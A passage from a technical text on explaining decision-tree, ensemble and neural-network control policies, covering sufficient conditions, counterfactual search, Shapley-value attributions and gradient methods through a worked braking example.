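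The longest paths shrank the most. In a tree for thyroid data, a path with 40 tests reduced to five or six features. Part of this reduction comes from counting features instead of tests, because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path.

Izza and colleagues also report that redundant paths cover 20.1% of the feature space with Interpretable AI and 37.7% with ITI. These figures count every combination of values equally, but a policy visits some combinations more often than others. Tree A's redundant path, for example, covers one of the four combinations but only 10% of the states on the road. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures how often the user of a tree policy would meet a redundant path.

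An explanation without redundancy may not be the only one. For one path with ten tests in a tree trained on the coil2000 dataset, Izza and colleagues found 39 different sufficient conditions, each with two to four features. The order in which the algorithm tries to drop features determines which of the 39 it returns. A user who sees only that one could easily overestimate the importance of its features.

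### Whether a redundant path is unfaithful

A redundant path is a completely faithful record of the computation. Tree A tests G before C, which matters if the gap sensor fails. The path is also a true guarantee, since any car with a long gap that is closing fast will brake, but the extra features make the guarantee narrower than it could be.

The path becomes misleading when a reader assumes that every feature on it helped cause the action. G=0 did not help cause braking at (0,1), and the path does not show this. The same problem affects tests that use the features on a tree's path as the known correct explanation, which a later section covers.

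Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong for trees in general. Their algorithm shortens a path almost instantly, and a reader loses little by seeing a path of two or three tests whole. But their criticism is fair when someone presents the raw path of a deep tree, such as the 15-level trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to drone policies, as the reason for an action.

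### The same questions for a network

The same one-at-a-time removal works for a multilayer perceptron, with a solver replacing the comparison of paths. After each removal, the solver searches for a state that matches the current one on the remaining features but gets a different action. If it proves that no such state exists, the removed feature was unnecessary.

The braking network computes h = max(0, 1 − 2G − 2C) and brakes when the score 0.5 − h is positive. At (0,1), C=1 suffices: if C is fixed at 1 and G is free, the expression inside the maximum is −1 − 2G, which is negative for both values of G, so h is 0 and the network brakes. G=0 does not suffice, because if G is fixed at 0, C=0 gives h=1 and a score of −0.5. The only sufficient condition is C=1, as it was for the trees.

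With one hidden unit, this takes a line of algebra. In a larger network, each hidden unit can be zero or positive depending on the free features, and the number of combinations can double with every unit. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are to answer in the worst case. Like the braking example, their models have features with values 0 or 1 and two possible outputs. A linear policy here compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

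| Question about one state | Decision tree | Linear policy | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the action? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is any set of at most k features sufficient? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the remaining features give a certain action? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

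"Polynomial" time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check an example that proves the answer is yes, such as a changed state in which the policy chooses a different action, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check an example that proves the answer is no, such as a state that breaks the guarantee. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete question is probably harder still, because even checking whether a proposed small set of features suffices is a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones.

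The tree's advantage is clear in the first row. An algorithm can work up from the leaves of Tree A, recording at each node how many features of (1,1) must change to reach "drive on". The count is 0 at the "drive on" leaf, and the "brake" leaves are ruled out. The count is 1 at the test of C, because C must change to 0, and 2 at the root, because G must also change to 0. The algorithm visits each node only once. Much of the difficulty for MLPs arises because ReLU units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula. A method that was fast for every network would also solve logic puzzles that have no known fast solution.

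The NP-complete entry for trees is consistent with the fast algorithm of Izza and colleagues because the two concern different problems. The algorithm finds a set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, whereas Barceló and colleagues ask for the smallest sufficient set. On the coil2000 path, dropping features in an unlucky order could leave four features when two would be enough. Finding the smallest set may still be feasible for ordinary trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports smallest sufficient sets for trees of various sizes, trained to recognise images of a handwritten 1.

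So trees are easier to explain than networks on all four questions, but not always easier than linear policies. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers whether the values of a set of features determine the output in every state. For the braking rule, only G and C together do this. Checking this is coNP-hard even for a linear model, although checking it for one state is easy.

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to explain. Using few layers does not avoid the problem, because the hardness results for MLPs already hold for networks with only a few. Barceló and colleagues showed that deeper networks are harder to explain, but only for large differences in depth, such as 6 layers against 36. To show this, they needed a finer theory of complexity, an unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

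### STACHE and exact search

If the states are discrete and the nearest counterfactual is not far away, a program can simply try nearby states. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for any deterministic policy they can query, whether it is a tree, a forest or a network. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then works outwards:

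1. Query the policy at the starting state and record its action.
2. Query the neighbours of that state.
3. If a neighbour gets the same action, add it to the robustness region and put its own neighbours in the queue.
4. If it gets a different action, record it as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. When the queue is empty, keep the counterfactuals nearest to the starting state.

The search cannot miss a nearest counterfactual, because every closer state gets the original action and so belongs to the region. A shorter version stops after checking every state at the same distance as the first counterfactual it finds. Even this can take a lot of computation. With 20 binary features, 1,351 states are within three changes of the starting state and 616,666 are within ten.

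On the braking rule, the search from (1,1) finds that the policy also brakes in (1,0) and (0,1), then reaches (0,0), where it does not brake, at distance 2. The search from (0,1) reaches (0,0) at distance 1. The robustness region is the same three braking states in both cases, so its size does not measure how close the policy is to changing its action.

This matters for how Elashkin and Grumberg interpret their results. They studied a network at three stages of training on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to one of four stops. In a state where the taxi was beside the passenger, the untrained network drove into a wall, and the region had 9 states. The half-trained and fully trained networks both picked up the passenger, each with a region of 3 states. In another state, where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, the half-trained network went the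 wrong way with a region of 1 state, and the fully trained network went the right way with a region of 125 states.

They conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that need precision, such as a pickup, and enlarges the regions for general navigation. But the figures compare regions for different actions, such as driving north and picking up, and the detailed evidence covers only one state of each kind. The results show more clearly that a good region can be small or large depending on the task.

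The counterfactuals are more informative. If the taxi is one row away or the passenger is at a different stop, the trained network correctly drives instead of attempting a pickup. The states in the pickup region differ only in destination, which Elashkin and Grumberg describe as irrelevant to whether a pickup is legal. But there are four destinations and only three states in the region, so one destination must change the action. If that destination is the passenger's current location, the ride would already be over and the change in action would be harmless.

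They also tested a network on MiniGrid, where an agent walks across a small grid to a goal. In one state, the agent moved forward with a region of only 2, and starting one cell higher changed the action to a right turn. They call this brittle, but any policy that turns at some point must act differently in two neighbouring cells, so the change alone does not show a fault. Comparing both actions with those of an optimal policy would show whether there is one.

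### Counterfactuals when actions are continuous

If a policy sets brake pressure instead of choosing whether to brake, almost any change in the state will alter the action slightly. A counterfactual then needs a threshold, such as a state in which the pressure would be at least 20% lower. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by looking for different actions instead of different states. Given a recorded episode, they search for a similar sequence of actions that starts in the same state and earns a higher return. If the recorded actions are aₜ and the new ones a′ₜ, the distance between the sequences is

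D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the recorded action means that doubling a small dose counts about as much as doubling a large one. Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, where λ sets the price of departing from the recording. The training algorithm is TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous actions.

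The example is a simulated patient with diabetes. Over one hour, the recorded insulin doses had a return of 12.8, while a similar sequence of doses had a return of 13.7 because it kept blood glucose closer to its target. Users can also fix the action taken in certain states. Here, the better sequence kept to a fixed dose of 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL, as a doctor's instruction might require.

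This could help a patient or an engineer who wants a better result, but it explains little about the policy that produced the recording. The method takes its starting point and the actions to stay close to from that policy, but does not examine which features determined them. The improvement may also be partly luck, because the environment can respond at random and the new sequence is not run under the same random events as the old one.

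### Whether the counterfactual states can occur

Dong and colleagues' sequences at least pass through states that the simulator can produce, because they come from running a policy in it. A search over feature values can return states that never occur. For example, Taxi has 500 combinations of feature values, but only 404 can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their destination while the taxi is somewhere else. This can't happen because the game never starts with the passenger at their destination, and it ends when the passenger is delivered.

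The two pickup counterfactuals above are ordinary situations, with the taxi a row away or the passenger at another stop. Moving the passenger to the destination stop is also a single change, but it produces one of the 96 impossible states. That state never appeared in training, so the network's action there may be arbitrary. Elashkin and Grumberg say that their regions include states that may be unreachable, but do not report how many of the 125 navigation states can occur.

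A counterfactual that describes an impossible state is still true of the function the network computes, but it is a poor guide to what the policy will do in use. Sufficient conditions can be longer than they need to be in practice, because they must also hold for combinations of inputs that may never arise. If a policy braked exactly when G and C were both 1, and a short gap never occurred without fast closing, then G=1 would be enough in practice, but the formal definition would still require both. The logical encoding that Izza and colleagues use for trees can include rules that exclude impossible states, and the computation remains fast if each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, so does that one".

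A possible state can also be rare. From (0,0), the nearest counterfactuals are (1,0) and (0,1), each with a probability of 0.1. The state (1,1) needs two changes but has a probability of 0.4.

Keeping only the counterfactuals that appear in the demonstrator's recording can hide a clone's faults. For example, the clone that learned "brake if G=1" was trained on a recording without the state (0,1). At (1,1), its nearest counterfactual is (0,1), where it drives on although the demonstrator would brake. Filtering by the recording would discard this state and leave (0,0), the same counterfactual that a correct clone has, so the explanation would no longer show the fault. A better check is to run the clone and see which states it reaches.

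## Shapley-value attributions for trees, ensembles and networks

Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to a policy's choice of action, whereas sufficient conditions and counterfactuals only pick out features. A feature's attribution is positive if its value pushes the policy towards an action and negative if it pushes the policy away. For example, when a short gap is closing fast, G and C each get an attribution of 0.2 for braking.

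The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. A player's value depends on what it adds to the groups it could join. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite their different numbers of seats.

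### The formula and its axioms

For a policy, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the policy's output when only the features in the set S are known. In the braking example, the output is 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. An equivalent procedure is to reveal the features one at a time in random order and note how much the output changes when feature i appears. The average change over all orders is φᵢ. With two features there are only two orders, so

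φ_G = ½ [v(G) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(G,C) − v(C)],

where v(∅) is the output when no feature is known.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two policies are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that change the output equally, whichever others are known, get equal attributions.
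- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms (efficiency, linearity and symmetry), although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Giving every feature an equal share of the total satisfies those three axioms but violates nullity, because it credits features that change nothing.

### What the axioms leave open

A policy needs a value for every feature, so it defines v only for the full feature set. For any smaller set, the analyst has to choose how to fill in the missing values, and the Shapley axioms don't determine that choice.

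The marginal version, also called interventional, draws the missing values from the background distribution without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from background states that match the known features. If f is the policy's output, x the state to explain and X a random background state, then

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

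The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but G and C are correlated. In state (0,1), the value with neither feature known is 0.6, the overall share of braking. If only C=1 is known, the car brakes whatever the gap, so v(C) is 1 in both versions. If only G=0 is known, v(G) is the share of states with C=1. The marginal version takes this share over all states, which gives 0.5, and the conditional version takes it over states with a long gap, which gives 0.2. The marginal attributions are therefore −0.05 for G and 0.45 for C, and the conditional ones are −0.20 and 0.60. Both pairs add up to 0.4, as efficiency requires.

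The two versions give different attributions for the faulty clone, which brakes only when G=1. In state (1,1), the marginal version attributes 0.5 to G and 0 to C, which matches what the clone computes. The conditional version attributes 0.35 to G and 0.15 to C, because knowing that the car is closing fast makes a short gap more likely. An engineer who used the conditional version to check whether the clone had learned to use closing speed would wrongly conclude that it had.

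The marginal version also has a fault. It can query the policy about states that never occur, such as the impossible ones in Taxi, so Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version. They add that most trained models use every feature to some extent, so giving zero to unused features rarely matters. This argument is less convincing for small trees, which often leave features out, and for clones, where an ignored feature may be the fault the engineer is looking for. The marginal version seems better for finding out what a clone computes, and the conditional version for finding out what an observer can infer from each feature.

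### Two equivalent trees, two explanations

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for trees and tree ensembles, has two variants. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal attributions from a sample of background states. The older, path-dependent variant doesn't need a background sample. It computes v(S) by moving down the tree, following the state's branch at nodes that test a feature in S. At other nodes, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that took it.

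Lundberg and colleagues meant this to approximate the conditional version, but the result depends on the order in which the tree tests the features. Suppose only G=0 is known. In Tree A, which tests G first, the walk takes the long-gap branch, then reaches the test of C. One in five training states on that branch has C=1, so v(G) is 0.2. In Tree B, the walk reaches the test of C at the root, where half the training states have C=1, so v(G) is 0.5.

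| Method, at G=0, C=1 | v(∅) | v(G) | v(C) | v(G,C) | φ for G | φ for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Path-dependent, Tree A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Path-dependent, Tree B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The long gap seems to count against braking four times as strongly on Tree A as on Tree B, although both trees compute the same rule. Neither tree has a mechanism for averaging over both branches when a sensor fails, so the difference does not describe how the trees reach their decisions.

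In other cases even the sign can change. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove this with a tree that outputs 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low with probability 0.2, both are high with probability 0.6, and each mixed combination has probability 0.1. When both are low, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature 4.25 if the tree tests that feature first, and −1.25 if an equivalent tree tests the other one first. The marginal and conditional values are both 1.5 in this example, whichever tree is used, so neither path-dependent value matches them. The 4.25 stays the same as the sample grows.

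*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion with a different pair of equivalent trees. The two trees are almost equally good by the impurity measure that guides training, so an algorithm could plausibly grow either. Yet for a sizeable part of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree.

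The problem also appears in real datasets. Liu and colleagues trained boosted ensembles on 96 public datasets and compared the importance of the leading effects of single features and feature combinations. In 33 datasets, path-dependent estimates differed by more than 30% from marginal estimates that used all the background data. Marginal estimates that used only 100 background states differed by that much in 9 datasets. A small background sample therefore usually approximates the full marginal estimates better than the path-dependent method does. Users may not know which variant they have. The SHAP package now defaults to the interventional (marginal) variant, while XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent one.

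### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

With 20 features, there are over a million sets S. TreeSHAP avoids enumerating them by treating each leaf separately. A leaf's contribution to v(S) is its output multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path. If feature j is known, its factor pⱼ is 1 when the state passes the leaf's tests on j and 0 when it doesn't. If j is unknown, its factor qⱼ is the share of training data that took the leaf's branch at those tests. Features not on the path don't affect the leaf's contribution.

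The weight of a set of features in Shapley's formula depends only on the set's size. TreeSHAP can therefore keep one running total per size, instead of one per set, as it goes down a path. A path with ten features needs about ten totals instead of 1,024.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replace the sum with an integral. For a leaf with output c, it is

φᵢ = c (pᵢ − qᵢ) ∫₀¹ Π [(1 − t) qⱼ + t pⱼ] dt,

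where the product runs over the other features on the path. The variable t is the probability that each of these features is known, and averaging over t reproduces Shapley's weights.

In the path-dependent calculation for Tree A in state (0,1), the leaf "G=0, C=1, brake" has p = 1 for both features, with q = 0.5 for G and 0.2 for C. C receives 0.8 times the average of 0.5 + 0.5t, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. G receives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 from this leaf and −0.50 from the leaf "G=1, brake", which a long gap rules out, so its total is −0.20.

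Interventional TreeSHAP applies the same idea to one background state at a time. Each q is then 1 if that state passes the leaf's tests and 0 if it doesn't, and the algorithm averages the results over the background sample. The running time is therefore proportional to the size of that sample.

Liu and colleagues avoid most of that computation with FastPD, an algorithm that goes through the background data once. For every leaf and every set of features on its path, it records how many background states would reach the leaf if the tests on those features were skipped. Explaining a state then only requires looking up these counts. With 20 trees of depth 5, 8,000 background states and 8,000 states to explain, FastPD took 1.26 seconds, interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds, and path-dependent TreeSHAP took less than 0.1 seconds. The programs were written in different languages, so the exact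 ratios mean little, but the running time of interventional TreeSHAP grew with the square of the number of states, while FastPD's grew roughly linearly.

In CatBoost, another boosting library, every node at the same depth of a tree makes the same test. Filom and colleagues use this symmetry to compute each leaf's marginal attributions in advance, so explaining a state takes one look-up per tree.

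### What the attributions explain in an ensemble

Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can explain an ensemble by computing attributions for each tree and combining them. These attributions explain the ensemble's combined score or vote share, which may differ from the action it chooses.

The earlier forest combines a test of G, a test of C and Tree A, and in state (0,1) it brakes by two votes to one. The marginal attributions for the share of votes are the averages of those for the three trees, −0.18 for G and 0.32 for C. The attributions for the forest's action are −0.05 for G and 0.45 for C, the same as for the single trees. So if two policies always take the same action but have different scores, their explanations can differ, even under a method that gives equivalent functions the same attributions.

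When a boosted ensemble gives each action its own score, the car takes the action with the highest score. Explaining why it brakes rather than drives on therefore requires attributions for the difference between the two scores, not just for the "brake" score. Because Shapley values are linear, these can be computed by subtracting the attributions for "drive on" from those for "brake".

### KernelSHAP for a network

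An MLP has no leaves, so TreeSHAP doesn't apply. Exact Shapley values are also harder to compute. If the missing features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, v(S) is the fraction of their settings in which the policy brakes. Counting those settings is fast for a tree but #P-complete for an MLP.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values by querying the network:

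1. Draw a sample of feature sets, leaving out the empty set and the full set.
2. For each set S, keep those features at their current values and fill in the others from B background states. Run the network on all B and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. Choose the attributions for which v(∅) plus the attributions of the features in S comes closest to v(S) across the sample, by weighted least squares. The attributions must add up to the full difference in output.

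Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the weight for a set of k features as

(n − 1) / [(n choose k) · k · (n − k)].

Small sets and nearly complete ones get the largest weights. If the regression includes every set, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

For the braking network, the only sets are {G} and {C}. In state (0,1), their marginal values are 0.5 and 1, which differ from v(∅) by −0.1 and 0.4. These differences add up to 0.3, but the attributions must add up to 0.4. Because the two sets have equal weight, least squares adds 0.05 to each difference, which gives −0.05 for G and 0.45 for C. Interventional TreeSHAP gives the same values for the trees.

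With 20 features and 100 background states, evaluating every subset of features would take about 105 million runs of the network. Sampling 2,000 subsets takes 200,000 runs, but the attributions then contain sampling error, and features with similar Shapley values may swap ranks from one sample to the next.

| Method | Works on | How it fills in missing features | Cost of explaining one state |
|---|---|---|---|
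| Direct sum | any policy | marginal | 2ⁿ · B policy runs |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | trees | training shares at each node | T · L · D² steps |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | trees | marginal | T · L · B steps |
| FastPD | trees | marginal | T · 2^(D+F) steps, after preparation costing B times as much |
| KernelSHAP | any policy | usually marginal | m · B policy runs, plus a regression |

T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree, D the maximum depth, F the maximum number of features a tree tests, and m the number of sets that KernelSHAP samples. The step counts leave out constant factors, so they show only how running time grows.

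*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) notes that the SHAP package offers only approximations that treat features as independent. Earlier researchers who applied it to reinforcement learning therefore assumed independence, whether or not they meant to.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

So far, the attributions have concerned what the policy does. Someone might instead ask which features help the policy earn its return. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues separate these questions in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). It has three targets, each with its own definition of v(S):

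- Behaviour: the average probability of the action, over the states the policy visits that match the known features.
- Outcome: the return the policy would actually earn if it had to act on the known features alone in this state, but saw everything in all others.
- Prediction: the average of an estimate of the return, such as the policy's own value function, over visited states that match the known features.

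Their main example is a vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left leads to an equally short route. The sign at the second junction points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right there takes the vehicle off the map. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

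| Target | Direction and distance, first junction | Direction and distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Outcome (return earned) | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. Its prediction attributions are negative because this sign appears when the vehicle still has two turns to make, and the return from there is below the average of 8.5. At the second junction, a vehicle that could not see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, so the sign affects both behaviour and outcome.

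SVERL gives distance half the credit for the vehicle's behaviour, even though the vehicle never uses it. This happens because SVERL normally uses conditional values, and with only two junctions, the distance reveals the direction. With marginal values, direction would get 0.5 and distance would get 0.

Earlier studies had explained agents by applying SHAP to their value functions. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues used a small grid to show that this explains how the function estimates returns, but may reveal little about why the agent acts as it does. The best action is north in all four states. The estimated return for going north is 8 from the two lower states and 9 from the two upper ones. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the estimate from 8.5 to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a prediction attribution of −0.5. But the agent would go north without knowing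 its position, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its behaviour or its return.

Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite problem, with every square getting a prediction attribution of zero. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimated return is always zero. When the agent must block a winning move, however, the outcome attributions are largest for the two squares the opponent has taken.

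Attributions for different targets can even have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. An agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. This clue gets positive attributions for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows the options. Its attribution for the prediction is negative, because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

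The distinction between behaviour and outcome attributions also matters for a clone. In the earlier example, the penalty for wrongly driving on was 10 in state (1,0) and 0.1 in state (0,1). The conditional behaviour attributions are the same size in both states, 0.60 for the feature that calls for braking and −0.20 for the other. If the car doesn't return to the same state, the outcome attributions are 6 and −2 in (1,0), but only 0.06 and −0.02 in (0,1). An engineer deciding which sensor to make more reliable needs the outcome attributions, while someone checking what the clone has learned needs the behaviour attributions.

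### Learning to estimate the values

Computing exact SVERL attributions requires averaging over the states for every set of features. Beechey and colleagues came close to the practical limit with a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate the attributions.

To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the action probability from a state with some features blanked out. Different states can share the same remaining features, so the best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional v(S). A second network takes the full state and outputs all the attributions at once. It is trained on the same least-squares problem as KernelSHAP, and a final correction spreads any shortfall equally across the attributions so that they sum to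 the correct total. After training, explaining a new state takes only one pass through the second network.

Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A value just under 0.01 would mean a typical error of nearly 0.1, which is large compared with attributions such as 0.25, although the actual errors may have been much smaller. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second. Replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state avoided this and halved the training time.

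They also trained the networks on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where nobody can compute the exact values. Training converged after roughly a million updates per network, and the number of updates hardly changed with the size of the game. This shows that the method can run at that scale, but not that its attributions are accurate there, because a low error in the second network means only that it fits the first network's estimates.

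FastSVERL needs states that the policy itself visits. In another experiment, training it on states from earlier versions of the policy made its estimates less accurate, and reweighting the data recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Using the demonstrator's recordings could cause the same problem if the clone drifts away from the recorded states.

### Objections to treating the values as importance

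In state (0,1), C=1 is sufficient for braking, so changing the gap G can't change the action. Yet G gets an attribution of −0.05 or −0.20. Someone who assumes that the action depends on every feature with a non-zero attribution would wrongly include the gap.

A Shapley value averages over situations in which the other features are unknown. If closing speed is unknown, learning that the gap is long does make braking less likely. This is a good defence of the value assigned to the gap, but not of calling that value the gap's importance for this action.

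Liu and colleagues object that Shapley values combine a feature's own effect with its interactions. Each attribution is the feature's own effect plus half of each interaction with one other feature, a third of each interaction with two others, and so on. Suppose one policy brakes if either of two features is 1, and another brakes only if both are. In state (1,1), the marginal attributions are 0.2 for each feature under the first policy and 0.3 under the second. From these numbers alone, a reader can't tell whether one feature would have been enough to make the policy brake.

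The separate effects do show the difference. For the "either" rule, each feature has an effect of 0.4 and the interaction is −0.4, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is known. For the "both" rule, each feature has an effect of only 0.1 and the interaction is 0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all the effects, which FastPD can provide with little extra computation. But n features can have up to 2ⁿ effects, so in practice Liu and colleagues suggest keeping only those for single features and pairs, and stating how much this shortened version differs from the model.

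The attributions also depend on the background distribution. On the usual road, the car brakes 60% of the time, so braking in state (1,1) leaves 0.4 to divide between the features, and each gets 0.2. On a nearly empty road, where 97% of states are (0,0) and the other three have 1% each, there is 0.97 to divide, so each feature gets 0.485, even though the policy and the state are the same. If a clone has drifted from its demonstrator, using the demonstrator's states as the background could change the attributions in the same way.

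Different attribution methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They argue that what each method measures depends on its assumptions, so asking which attribution is correct usually makes no sense until those assumptions are stated. They propose a checklist for reporting them.

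This explains much of the disagreement in the braking example. The marginal and conditional attributions differ because they correctly measure different things. The reply doesn't justify path-dependent TreeSHAP, which measures neither consistently. A bar chart labelled "feature importance" also looks the same whichever method produced it, so readers have to work out what was measured. A chart for a clone should at least state which output it explains, how missing features are filled in, and whether the background states come from the clone or the demonstrator.

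## Gradients, linear regions and hidden units in MLP policies

KernelSHAP explains a multilayer perceptron from its outputs alone. An engineer with the weights can also calculate how the score responds to a small change in each feature, write out the formula the network applies in a given state, or examine and alter the hidden units.

A second network for the braking rule makes these methods easier to compare. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(G + C) and h₂ = ReLU(G + C − 1), and its score is

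z = ReLU(G + C) − ReLU(G + C − 1).

The car brakes when the score z exceeds 0.5. As G + C rises from 0 to 1, z rises with it. Beyond 1, the second unit cancels any further rise in the first, so z stays at 1. Therefore z is 0 in (0,0) and 1 in the other three states. The features can also take values between 0 and 1, such as G = 0.3 for a gap that is slightly short.

Gradient methods explain z instead of the action, because the action changes only where z crosses 0.5 and its gradient is zero everywhere else. If a policy has one score per action, the quantity to explain is the difference between two scores, as with boosted ensembles.

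### Gradient saliency

The gradient of z with respect to a feature is the rate at which z changes when only that feature changes. Gradient saliency uses the size of this rate as the feature's importance. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every feature.

In (1,1), both hidden units are active. A small increase in G raises h₁ and h₂ equally, so the two effects cancel and the gradient is zero. The same is true of C. These zero gradients correctly describe small changes, since a slightly longer gap would leave z at 1. But someone who treats the gradients as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that neither G nor C explains why the car brakes.

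Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of this problem. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Using the gradient as the attribution therefore violates their sensitivity requirement, under which a feature must get a non-zero attribution if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different outputs.

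The earlier braking network, with h = max(0, 1 − 2G − 2C), has a zero gradient in all three braking states because its only hidden unit is off in each of them. The new network has a corner at (0,1), where the gradient is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The two networks take the same action in every state on the road but can have different saliency in those states, because gradients depend on how the score changes between them.

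Gradients also depend on units. Recording the gap in kilometres instead of metres makes its gradient a thousand times larger, so comparing the raw gradients of a distance and a speed means little.

### Integrated gradients

To get past flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline state x′ to the state x. With f as the score, the integrated gradient of feature i is

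IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the state. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal α, so G + C = 2α. Both gradients are 1 until G + C reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that. Their average is 0.5, so each feature gets 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the difference in score between the two states. This property is called completeness. It is the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values, and it can be used to check the calculation. A program has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at several points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%. With only five evenly spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), two fall in the half of the path where the score rises, so each feature gets 0.4. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that five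 points are too few.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely:

| State explained | Baseline | Score at baseline | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | the average state, (0.5,0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | states drawn from the road | 0.6 on average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

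Sarpong and Commey list the average state among the standard baselines. It is a poor choice here because the network already brakes at (0.5,0.5), so there is no difference left to explain. Averaging over baselines drawn from the road gives each input 0.2, the same as the marginal Shapley values.

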